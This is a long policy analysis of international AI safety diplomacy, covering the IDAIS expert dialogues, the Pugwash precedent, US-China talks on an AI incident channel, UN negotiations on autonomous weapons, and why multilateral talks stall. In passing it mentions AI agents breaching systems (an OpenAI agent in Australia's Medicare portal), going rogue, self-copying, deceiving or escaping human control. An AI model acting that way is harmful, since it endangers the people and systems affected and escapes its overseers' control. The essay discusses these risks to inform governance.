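Some meetings benefit from being more open. At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, scientists discussed the hazards of combining DNA from different organisms. The main organizer, Paul Berg, thought inviting journalists made the recommendations more legitimate because nobody could call the meeting secret. Inviting journalists would suit a dialogue on public safety standards better than one on how two armies might avoid a crisis.

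The two sides did not really agree if they publish differing accounts of the dialogue. If they spend the whole final day negotiating the wording of a joint statement, a summary would have been enough.

### Step 8: Carry the results to officials

Participants can brief their own governments on the results in private, present them jointly, or publish them. Private briefings fit most easily into normal government work, and officials can adopt an idea without saying where they found it. Joint presentations show that both sides understand the results the same way. Publication alone works best when an organisation is already looking for rules, as when the US National Institutes of Health adopted the scientists' recommendations after the Asilomar conference.

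Before sending invitations, an organiser should find at least one official in each capital who wants the result. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in unofficial talks run by the American think tank CSIS, told KPBS that such talks need some support from both governments. Some participants said the Trump administration was less engaged than earlier administrations.

The dialogue has failed if, three months later, nobody can name an official who has read its results. A more serious failure would be a government accusing participants of conducting foreign policy without permission. To prevent this, facilitators can repeat that everyone speaks only for themselves, and keep the discussion on AI.

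### What IDAIS has changed

The London text is the most detailed of the later statements. In the English version in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predict that non-state groups with minimal capacity will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They want governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and possibly a delay before release. Voluntary promises would only supplement the compact. For models with downloadable weights, they recommend removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they accept that this would only slow its spread.

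Three later events resemble what IDAIS had asked for:

- **The Seoul summit, May 2024.** Two months after the Beijing meeting, the ministers' description of severe risks overlapped with its red lines on weapons, deception and self-copying. Zhipu's chief executive had signed those red lines before his company made its own commitments in Seoul.
- **China's AI safety association, February 2025.** The Venice participants discussed early warning thresholds, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) urged states to support AI safety institutes. Five months later the association appeared and called for such thresholds. Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who are all prominent in it, had signed in Venice.
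- **Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, July 2026.** Xi publicly mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, for the first time as far as contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* know.

None of these proves that IDAIS caused anything. Many of the same experts were also advising governments directly, and several Chinese groups already wanted to become the national institute. Xi may also have meant something else, as a DigiChina contributor thinks the party uses "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. The Chinese association is the strongest case because the people, the subject and the timing all fit, but even there IDAIS was probably one influence among several.

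Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue". He is judging his own work, so "only possible" may be too strong. But he links the talks to a specific decision by two governments, which nobody has yet done for IDAIS.

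### The historical test: Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a warning about nuclear war that Albert Einstein and other scientists had signed. They asked scientists to meet, and two years later 22 of them, including four from the Soviet Union, gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The 22 came from ten countries, according to New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024).

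Pugwash grew quickly, and by 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one of its conferences (Kraft and Sachse, 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). A committee chose the guests, often on a personal recommendation. From 1961, smaller working groups studied particular problems. Participants hoped to pass their ideas quietly to governments through political contacts.

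Some historians credit Pugwash with considerable influence on arms control. Kai-Henrik Barth, whom Kraft and Sachse quote, sees it as a source of ideas for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the reference entry *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a literature review for the funder Open Philanthropy found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in the 1963 treaty and in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists seven arms control agreements, up to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but credits Pugwash only with "useful background roles".

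The extent of the meetings' influence is still disputed. Kraft and Sachse point out that participants and biographers wrote many of the early accounts, and that historians still know little about how the organisation worked internally. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the talks made Soviet negotiators keener on wide limits but were probably not necessary for the final outcome. The cautious reading is that Pugwash helped governments reach agreements they already had reasons to want.

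Pugwash also shows how long this can take. The test ban came six years after the first conference and the missile defence treaty fifteen years after it, while IDAIS is only three years old. But organisers may not have that long, given the London signatories' forecast for cyberattacks. Pugwash is also an imperfect comparison because governments owned the weapons it discussed, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. A modern dialogue therefore has to persuade companies as well.

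### Leaks, propaganda and like-minded guests

One objection is that experts will give away useful knowledge. A participant who explains why a safety method fails may have to describe how the model works, and the listener may use that to build a more capable model. Guest and colleagues reply that the added risk is small, because researchers who want to share such ideas can already publish them, and those who don't will be especially careful in front of a rival. This is convincing for published work but less so for casual remarks at dinner, so the rule against technical details should cover the whole visit.

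Each side can also learn about the other through such talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that official AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Unofficial talks probably do the same to a lesser degree. But Chinese officials can see this too, so an organiser who advertises this benefit in Washington may lose participants from Beijing.

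Critics also fear that governments will use the talks as propaganda. Western opponents called Pugwash scientists communist "stooges", and President Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of similar attacks. Pugwash's leaders responded by inviting Western scientists from both left and right, some with ties to government, but this did little to satisfy their critics. Today critics worry that Beijing could use friendly meetings to look responsible while conceding nothing. Chinese participants are also likely to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs, which can limit what they say.

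Organisers can't fully prevent this, but they can make it harder by agreeing on one text in both languages, refusing to let a government announce the results alone, and choosing proposals that someone can check. Any government can look good by endorsing "responsible AI", but if both sides recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, it will be clear within a year or two which side has done it.

The hardest objection to answer is the last one, that dialogues gather people who already agree. The guide recommends inviting people who want to solve the problem under discussion, which tends to exclude anyone who doubts the problem is serious. The first four IDAIS lists don't include Arvind Narayanan or Sayash Kapoor, two sceptics who contributed to the International AI Safety Report.

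Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked people who had taken part in official US-China talks, and others active in unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve possible subjects for government talks. Both groups broadly thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The people from unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every subject.

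Governments learn something when Chinese and American experts agree, even if all those experts were already worried. Officials who doubt that the other side cares about a risk can see who is willing to sign. But the experts' agreement is weak evidence of what either government would accept, and optimistic participants may misjudge that. Before publishing a proposal, an organiser could show it to a few former negotiators from each country and ask what would make their old ministry refuse it.

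## Talks between the United States and China at larger meetings

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to much less than experts in unofficial dialogues recommend. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on AI and promised a channel for incidents, but the channel was not yet working in mid-November. American officials have since announced understandings on "guardrails" and on military AI, but China's account of the same talks is more general.

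### Why the two governments talk directly

A safety rule for frontier AI achieves little without both the United States and China, because most of the leading developers are in one or the other. Some risks arise mainly between the two countries, such as one side mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. When only these two governments negotiate, no third government can block a text, and fewer people learn about any weaknesses the two sides disclose.

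Trump opposes global rules on AI, but an agreement with Xi gives no international organisation authority over American companies. The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. If Chan is right, Chinese models catching up may make Trump less willing to talk.

Larger meetings give the United States and China dates for talks. In May 2026, Trump and Xi promised to support each other as hosts of that year's G20 and APEC summits, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Each president therefore had a reason to keep relations calm until his own summit was over. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) notes that Trump also invited Xi to Washington for a date that coincided with the UN General Assembly.

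APEC has 21 members, officially called "economies" so that Taiwan can take part, and the G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Neither has a mandate to handle AI incidents, but Trump and Xi can make a bilateral agreement without one and without the other members' approval. Lack of time is a bigger problem. The two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times, and they also had trade and Iran to discuss.

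### From Geneva to Washington

An APEC summit also led to the first official talks on AI. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold them when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. At the talks, held in Geneva the following May, American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint text and held no second round before Biden left office. But in November 2024, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

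Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the subject of talks on AI. The two governments created a Board of Trade during the visit, but it seemed designed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room", in the words of CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Talks on AI therefore needed a separate arrangement.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng began negotiating on AI safety in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks. The next day, Bessent announced a formal dialogue with an "incident line". Bessent wanted the two sides to agree next on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or non-state hackers, according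 to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). His public statements that week did not reflect what his Treasury Secretary was negotiating. Xi said during his visit that AI must always remain under human control.

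### Two accounts of the September agreement

Each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ mainly in their term for the technology.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
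| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". The White House said he and Xi had agreed to use the term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The ministry continued to write "AI" in its own texts.

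The difference could cause confusion during an emergency. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. An official who understood the word that way might conclude that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident". Even without agreeing on a name, negotiators could avoid the problem by defining incidents by their effects, such as unauthorised access to another state's systems.

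### What happened in Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the new dialogue held its November session. Bessent had said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but press reports describe no separate session of officials. The leaders' conversation may itself have been the promised "exchange". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted the White House's wording that way in September.

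Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it did not describe any specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Some reports went further, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which said the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". The best support for this is Trump's statement to reporters on 20 November that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no content or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His words describe a plan to write guardrails, and no official text supports the word "minimum". Still,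 even a vague plan is a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails.

Bessent was more specific the same day, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the two governments have not explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a human has to do, since an officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in a minute is involved but has little control.

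The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again. The whole G20 looks unlikely to agree on an AI safety text, because Trump opposes global rules and his government is the host. The United States and China could more easily use the summit to name the officials who will run the incident channel. They also have reasons not to wait, since their trade truce expires on 10 January and the new US Congress takes office that month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to push for stricter controls on chips (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

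### What the incident channel still lacks

In mid-November, the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials to warn each other, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)), but most of the practical details are missing.

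| Question | What officials have said | What they still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | It must be "serious" | A definition, with examples on both sides of the line |
| How soon must a warning go out? | "Promptly" | A deadline, and when it starts |
| Who staffs the channel? | Nothing public | An office in each capital with someone always on duty |
| What follows a warning? | Nothing public | Whether the other side must reply, and what it may do with the information |

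The definition of an incident affects who should staff the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP asked about the channel, gave three examples of possible incidents: a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI, and a market crash. A cybersecurity agency could deal with the second but would know little about the third. Bessent and He, who negotiated the arrangement, are economic officials, so they may have to hand the daily work to other parts of their governments.

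The victim of an attack may also notice it first, without knowing whose model was responsible. A channel that carries only warnings about a country's own models would not help in that case, so each side should also be able to ask the other whether the model is theirs.

Messages between the two governments also help only if the receiving side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If an agreement required the receiving side to acknowledge every message within an hour, silence would at least be a clear breach.

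The channel also depends on companies telling their governments about incidents. Bessent wants AI developers to be liable when their agents go rogue. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent incidents, but it may also make the company slower to admit one.

The United States and the Soviet Union solved several of these problems in 1987, when they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers were staffed around the clock and exchanged standard messages, for example before missile tests. In 2013 the American and Russian governments agreed to use the same link for cyber incidents. American and Chinese negotiators could adopt a similar arrangement without the arms treaties around it.

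### Where the two governments stand on global rules

At the APEC summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He accepted that AI had harmful elements needing careful management, but wanted governments to manage them without a global authority.

The American government does make agreements with groups of countries it chooses. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten governments promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. According to VOA's summary, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said, when asked about the declaration, that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

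China would rather write global rules at the UN, and it has also founded WAICO to promote cooperation, but it still talks to Washington. Bessent described the two countries as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*), a status that China doesn't get in a UN meeting. But if China settled the main rules with the United States alone, it would find it harder to present itself as the defender of countries that others leave out.

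The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Sourabh Gupta of ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US-China relations, thinks China would prefer broad talks that include technology cooperation, while the United States wants to limit exchanges of technology (ICAS's *Trump's Visit May Help Set the Groundwork for Both Sides*). China could lose interest if the talks never cover more than warnings, and the United States could leave if China uses them to ask for chips. Testing methods are a sensible second subject because Bessent has already proposed them and the two sides could start with published material.

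### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy a chip could still rent one over the internet from a data centre in another country. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict this remote access. The new licence requirement for chip shipments to Singapore and several other countries took effect on the day of the meeting.

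Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

In the short term, the export controls seem to make China more willing to talk. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was its best option. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new rules, and Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. But if China is talking mainly because it hopes to get better chips, its officials could decide that safety talks bring them nothing if they see no relief after several rounds.

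The American government is also divided over selling chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales, while Bessent has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ. Bessent's department helped draft the latest restrictions, so he represents both the American offer on safety and the policy China most wants to change. This will make it hard to keep the two subjects separate.

The negotiators were right to keep chips out of the first talks, because they can agree on whom to call after an accident without settling who may buy which chips. But if they tried to negotiate verified limits on computing power, they would have to discuss how many chips China has and where it got them.

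### Whether a bilateral deal should come first

One view is that the United States and China have to agree before anyone else can usefully join. Any wider agreement on frontier AI would be weak without them, and 190 governments could spend years negotiating a text that the two then ignore. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests is a good precedent, because the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated it among themselves and more than a hundred other states signed it within months.

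A deal between two states also leaves the others exposed. Under the September agreement, nobody would have had to warn Australia about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal. The two governments may choose a definition of "serious" that covers attacks on their own power grids but not a failure in a Kenyan hospital. The deal also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no trouble while both were in power, but Trump has only two years left in office.

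The channel itself is better kept bilateral for now, because a misunderstanding between the United States and China would be the most dangerous and adding members would delay the channel. Other governments can agree on terms and a reporting format while the two states decide who will answer calls. Waiting for a full bargain would be unwise in any case, because Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

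### What a wider body could add

**Technical advice** would be the easiest addition for both governments to accept. Experts from several countries could write a severity scale for AI incidents, with worked examples, and update it as agents become more capable. The UN's Scientific Panel could do this at the request of member states. The American government would probably accept the Evaluation network more readily, but China isn't a member. Either group could publish its scale, and the two governments could use it without joining anything.

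A neutral secretariat could keep an agreed record of past alerts, organise exercises and make sure the English and Chinese texts match. Urgent warnings should still go directly between Washington and Beijing, because a third party would slow them down and might leak them. The United States is unlikely to accept a secretariat inside the UN. A small office paid for by a host country is more realistic, and Switzerland now has an advantage over Singapore and the United Arab Emirates because, unlike them, it did not sign the San Francisco Declaration.

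The United States and China could begin **extending the channel to third states** by each promising to pass on any warning that concerns another country's systems. This would require a list of contacts but no new organisation. States that host large data centres or frontier developers could later connect to the channel directly. The American nuclear centre expanded similarly, from one link to Moscow to exchanging military notices with dozens of European states. Expansion would be much easier if the two governments wrote definitions and message formats that others could adopt unchanged.

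## Why talks stall inside institutions

Even if Washington and Beijing had a good relationship, talks in larger bodies could stall because of the body's own rules, its members' priorities, or a shortage of information, staff or time. Much of the best evidence comes from the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Those talks deal with military AI, but civilian talks can run into the same problems.

### The consensus rule

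The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 member states, which take decisions by consensus. A state can therefore hold out against a text it dislikes, even if it persuades no one, until the last night of talks, when the others must choose between a weaker text and none.

In 2023, CCW members asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025) on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input. By September 2026 most participants supported a draft. American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours of the final day revising it, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a Washington Post investigation. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that humans review targets chosen by AI. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks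 on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text also lost its references to design and development. The revised draft still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, ThePrint reported in March. Most governments disagreed, and at the CCW's review conference in November around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. But some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument over two years (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The conference did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. One diplomat who wanted new law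 told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules for the 2024 annual CCW meeting unless outside groups spoke only once each, after the states had finished. Delegates lost almost the whole first day and held the rest of the meeting informally. Two years later, in November 2026, Russian objections also forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. A chair who expects such objections should settle the rules weeks before the meeting.

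Supporters of a treaty have tried to apply pressure through the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. A 2025 resolution asked CCW members to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign coalition. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed negotiations, according to the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The pressure may have helped secure the two-year mandate, but it did not produce a commitment to negotiate.

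A voting rule such as the two-thirds majority at ISO would prevent a single state from blocking a text. States have to agree on such a rule when they set up a body, because under consensus any member can veto the change. They also have a reason to keep consensus, since major military powers might not attend without a veto. Brazil accepted in 2024 that having all the main states present was an advantage, but said it should not excuse "indefinite delays".

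### Different meanings of safety

Delegations can all support "safe AI" while having different dangers in mind. One may worry about a model that helps someone make a pathogen, another about a faulty benefits system, and a third about dependence on foreign companies. They agree on a text easily, and the disagreement appears only when they have to decide what to fund or test. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that international texts routinely list AI's opportunities alongside its risks. This lets governments sign without saying which they would prioritize.

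Western-led AI institutions and others have different priorities. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) rates 15 AI agreements and institutions from 0 to 2 on how much they emphasise closing the global divide in AI. Six of the eight Western-led ones scored 0 and none scored 2, while six of the other seven scored 2. The paper also gives each one an overall score by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. These scores range from −2 for the EU's AI Act to +2 for WAICO and the BRICS statement.

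Because the overall score uses subtraction, a body that works hard on both development and safety can get the same score as one that does neither. The score therefore doesn't measure how much a body cares about safety. The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, rated together, scored 0. WAICO's score is based on plans from before its founding agreement.

The Global Dialogue is an example of competing priorities, since its organisers gave more room to access and skills than to frontier safety. More than half of the written suggestions for it came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). People in developing countries may still want safety rules. Aneja and Gupta welcome the wider range of countries in the Dialogue but object to its assumption that more access to AI is always good. They want companies to face mandatory disclosure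 and "enforceable red lines".

An organiser can find out early whether delegations mean the same thing by "AI safety" by asking each to name one event it would want others to report. If the answers range from a biased hiring tool to an AI agent escaping human control, delegations need to agree on definitions before they draft a declaration. Shared definitions have worked before, as with the OECD's definition of an AI system. They don't settle priorities, though, so a government without frontier developers also needs something useful in return for taking part. Warnings about flaws in AI systems it has bought would help with both.

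### Evidence that is dangerous to share

To prove that a model can help build a weapon, a government may have to reveal how. If it keeps the details secret, other governments have to take its word, and the ones it most needs to convince often trust it least.

The World Health Organization faced this problem in 2012. Two research teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and American advisers wanted the journals to leave out the details. But those details might help health officials in countries with bird flu to spot dangerous mutations. The experts the organisation convened in Geneva found no practical way to give the details only to people who needed them, and recommended full publication after a delay. Both papers appeared that year.

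AI talks have mostly avoided the problem by leaving out the dangerous subjects, as the Evaluation network did in its July guidance. In other talks, one warning sign is a delegation that says it has seen alarming results but won't describe even the kind of test that produced them. Another is an official assessment that relies on company announcements for its most important claims.

Governments can publish a test's purpose, general method and result while keeping the questions secret, roughly as Canada's institute has proposed. Two institutes could also test the same model separately, each with its own secret questions. If both found the same danger, each would have better evidence without learning the other's methods.

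Closed meetings are sometimes necessary, but organisers should use them only for evidence that is dangerous to disclose. They can close the technical briefing and still let observers watch the drafting. The deletions from the autonomous weapons text came after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left the room, although discussing whether weapons should be predictable did not require secrecy.

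### What companies know and governments don't

Frontier developers know things about their models that governments can't easily find out, as Australia discovered when OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare breach. But Natorski finds that governments keep the final say over agendas, negotiations and implementation even when companies take part. Governments therefore often depend on information from companies that have a commercial interest in the decision.

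Companies can take part as observers, witnesses, or full members. Each arrangement carries some risk of capture, where the body begins to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee.

| | Observer status | Evidence session | Full membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company can do | Attend, submit papers and sometimes speak | Answer questions on a set subject | Help to make decisions, sometimes with a vote |
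| Example | Outside organisations at CCW meetings | OpenAI at the Australian parliamentary inquiry | Employers' representatives at the International Labour Organization |
| Main benefit | Steady access to technical knowledge | Answers on the record | Companies share responsibility for carrying out the result |
| Risk of capture | Moderate, mainly through lobbying between sessions | Lower, if there are independent witnesses | High |

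How much observers can contribute depends on the rules. Under Russia's 2024 proposal, observers would have spoken only after the states had finished discussing every subject, too late to correct a technical mistake. More generous rules also have a drawback, because a company with staff at every meeting has many chances to promote its own interests. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises research in which non-state groups lobby to shape international agreements, and other work suggesting that they take part largely to protect or increase their own resources.

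Evidence sessions work best when officials ask the questions. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told the Security Council in September 2026 what they wanted governments to do. The Australian inquiry got a more useful answer from OpenAI, which explained its late Medicare warning. But witnesses choose what to reveal, so an international body should also ask for documents afterwards and hear from outside researchers. An international body can't compel anyone to answer, whereas a national parliament sometimes can.

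The Carnegie Endowment paper predicts that some AI bodies will give companies and civil society groups formal membership. This has worked at the International Labour Organization, where workers' representatives balance the employers. A body made up only of governments and AI developers would lack that counterweight. Membership makes the most sense when companies have to carry out what the body decides, such as a common format for incident reports, but they should not vote on limits for their own products.

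For most talks, the best way to involve companies is through evidence sessions, with observer status in technical working groups. One early sign of capture is that a company's draft circulates as the main working text because no delegation has the expertise to write another.

### Too few experts for too many meetings

A small foreign ministry may have one official for AI, who also covers cybersecurity or telecommunications. That person can read a draft in advance but can't check every amendment during an all-night session. The state then accepts a text it hasn't properly assessed, or relies on a larger ally's advice.

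The United States and Russia each had about ten legal experts at the September weapons talks. Many other delegations had a little over half that number, and the smallest probably had fewer. According to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes. The figures are approximate because they come from unnamed sources and documents that the newspaper reviewed.

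Governments also find it hard to attend every meeting. In July 2026, governments held the Global Dialogue in Geneva, the Evaluation network met in Seoul, and WAICO's founders gathered in Shanghai. The CCW conference in November overlapped with the APEC summit. Natorski notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance.

Shorter meetings, reluctant chairs and silence from small delegations after a new draft suggest that a process is running out of people or political interest. The 2025 annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reports that the meeting's Ugandan president had accepted the nomination on the understanding that the meeting would be short.

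States have tried to share the work. The African Group and the Arab Group make joint statements at the CCW, so one well-prepared delegate can speak for many governments. In September 2025, 42 states jointly asked to begin negotiations on the basis of the existing draft. The CCW's sponsorship programme pays for delegates from poorer countries to travel to meetings, but it doesn't provide them with a team of lawyers.

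Aneja and Gupta propose permanent regional processes with their own resources, which would let officials prepare closer to home. These would help only if they replaced some existing meetings. Banning new wording in the last 24 hours of a negotiation, except to correct errors, would take fewer resources. It would give small delegations time to consult their capitals and make it harder for large ones to use the deadline against everyone else.

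### Annual calendars

Diplomats usually work to a yearly schedule because governments have to consult ministries, book interpreters and agree on budgets. AI capabilities can change several times between meetings. By the time delegates discuss a report, companies may have already replaced the models it covers.

The 2023 mandate gave the weapons experts ten days of meetings a year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). They had about 30 days of meetings in total before the 2026 review conference, which is held only every five years. The new mandate runs until 2028. If the leading AI supercomputers keep doubling in performance every nine months, they will be about six times as powerful by then. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer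 robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations at once.

More meetings would not necessarily solve this, and they would put more strain on small delegations. Lack of time was not the only reason the weapons talks failed, since the main positions were clear before the final session. It is better to separate the parts of an agreement that can last, such as a duty to warn, from technical details that will soon be out of date.

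The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a good procedure for updating its rules. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change then binds all members without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement could use a similar procedure to update its list of reportable incidents. Short updates between full reports can also help keep the evidence current, and Yoshua Bengio's team published two of them in late 2025.

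Drafters should be wary of any text that names a particular model or fixes a computing threshold without a procedure for changing it. If a serious incident occurred the week after a meeting and members would have to wait until the following year to discuss it, the body needs a way to call an emergency session.

### Forum shopping

A government that can't get what it wants in one body may try another. Scholars of international relations call this forum shopping. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) lists four forms, all of which are possible in AI:

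- **Moving the issue.** States that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons also took the subject to the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto.
- **Leaving a body.** The United States is withdrawing from UNESCO, although its reasons go well beyond AI.
- **Creating a new body.** Guey and colleagues see WAICO as an example of what Morse and Keohane (2014) called "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build an institution to contest the rules of existing ones.
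- **Making bodies compete.** A state that belongs to both Western-led and Chinese-led organisations could ask each to improve on the other's offer of training.

Powerful states are usually best at moving talks to the institution that suits them, and the United States has led most of the successful cases. In the 1980s it helped move talks on patents and copyright from a UN agency into trade negotiations, where rich countries could offer access to their markets in return for concessions. Those negotiations produced a global agreement on intellectual property in 1994. Weaker states can also take an issue to other institutions. Developing countries raised concerns about the price of patented medicines at the World Health Organization and elsewhere, and in 2001 trade ministers confirmed that governments could license cheaper copies.

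States can also defend a forum because it suits them. In November 2024, 14 states, including China, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, called the CCW "the" or "the most" appropriate place to discuss autonomous weapons. A major military power has an obvious reason to prefer a body where it can block the result. But Luxembourg was also on the list, so that can't be the whole explanation. Even a state that wants strict rules has a good reason to favour the CCW, because all the main military powers take part.

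### Whether overlapping bodies help

When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. They signed the ban in Ottawa the next year, and more than 150 states eventually joined. A similar process led to a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. After the CCW failed to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2021, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, pointed to the conditions that had produced these two treaties.

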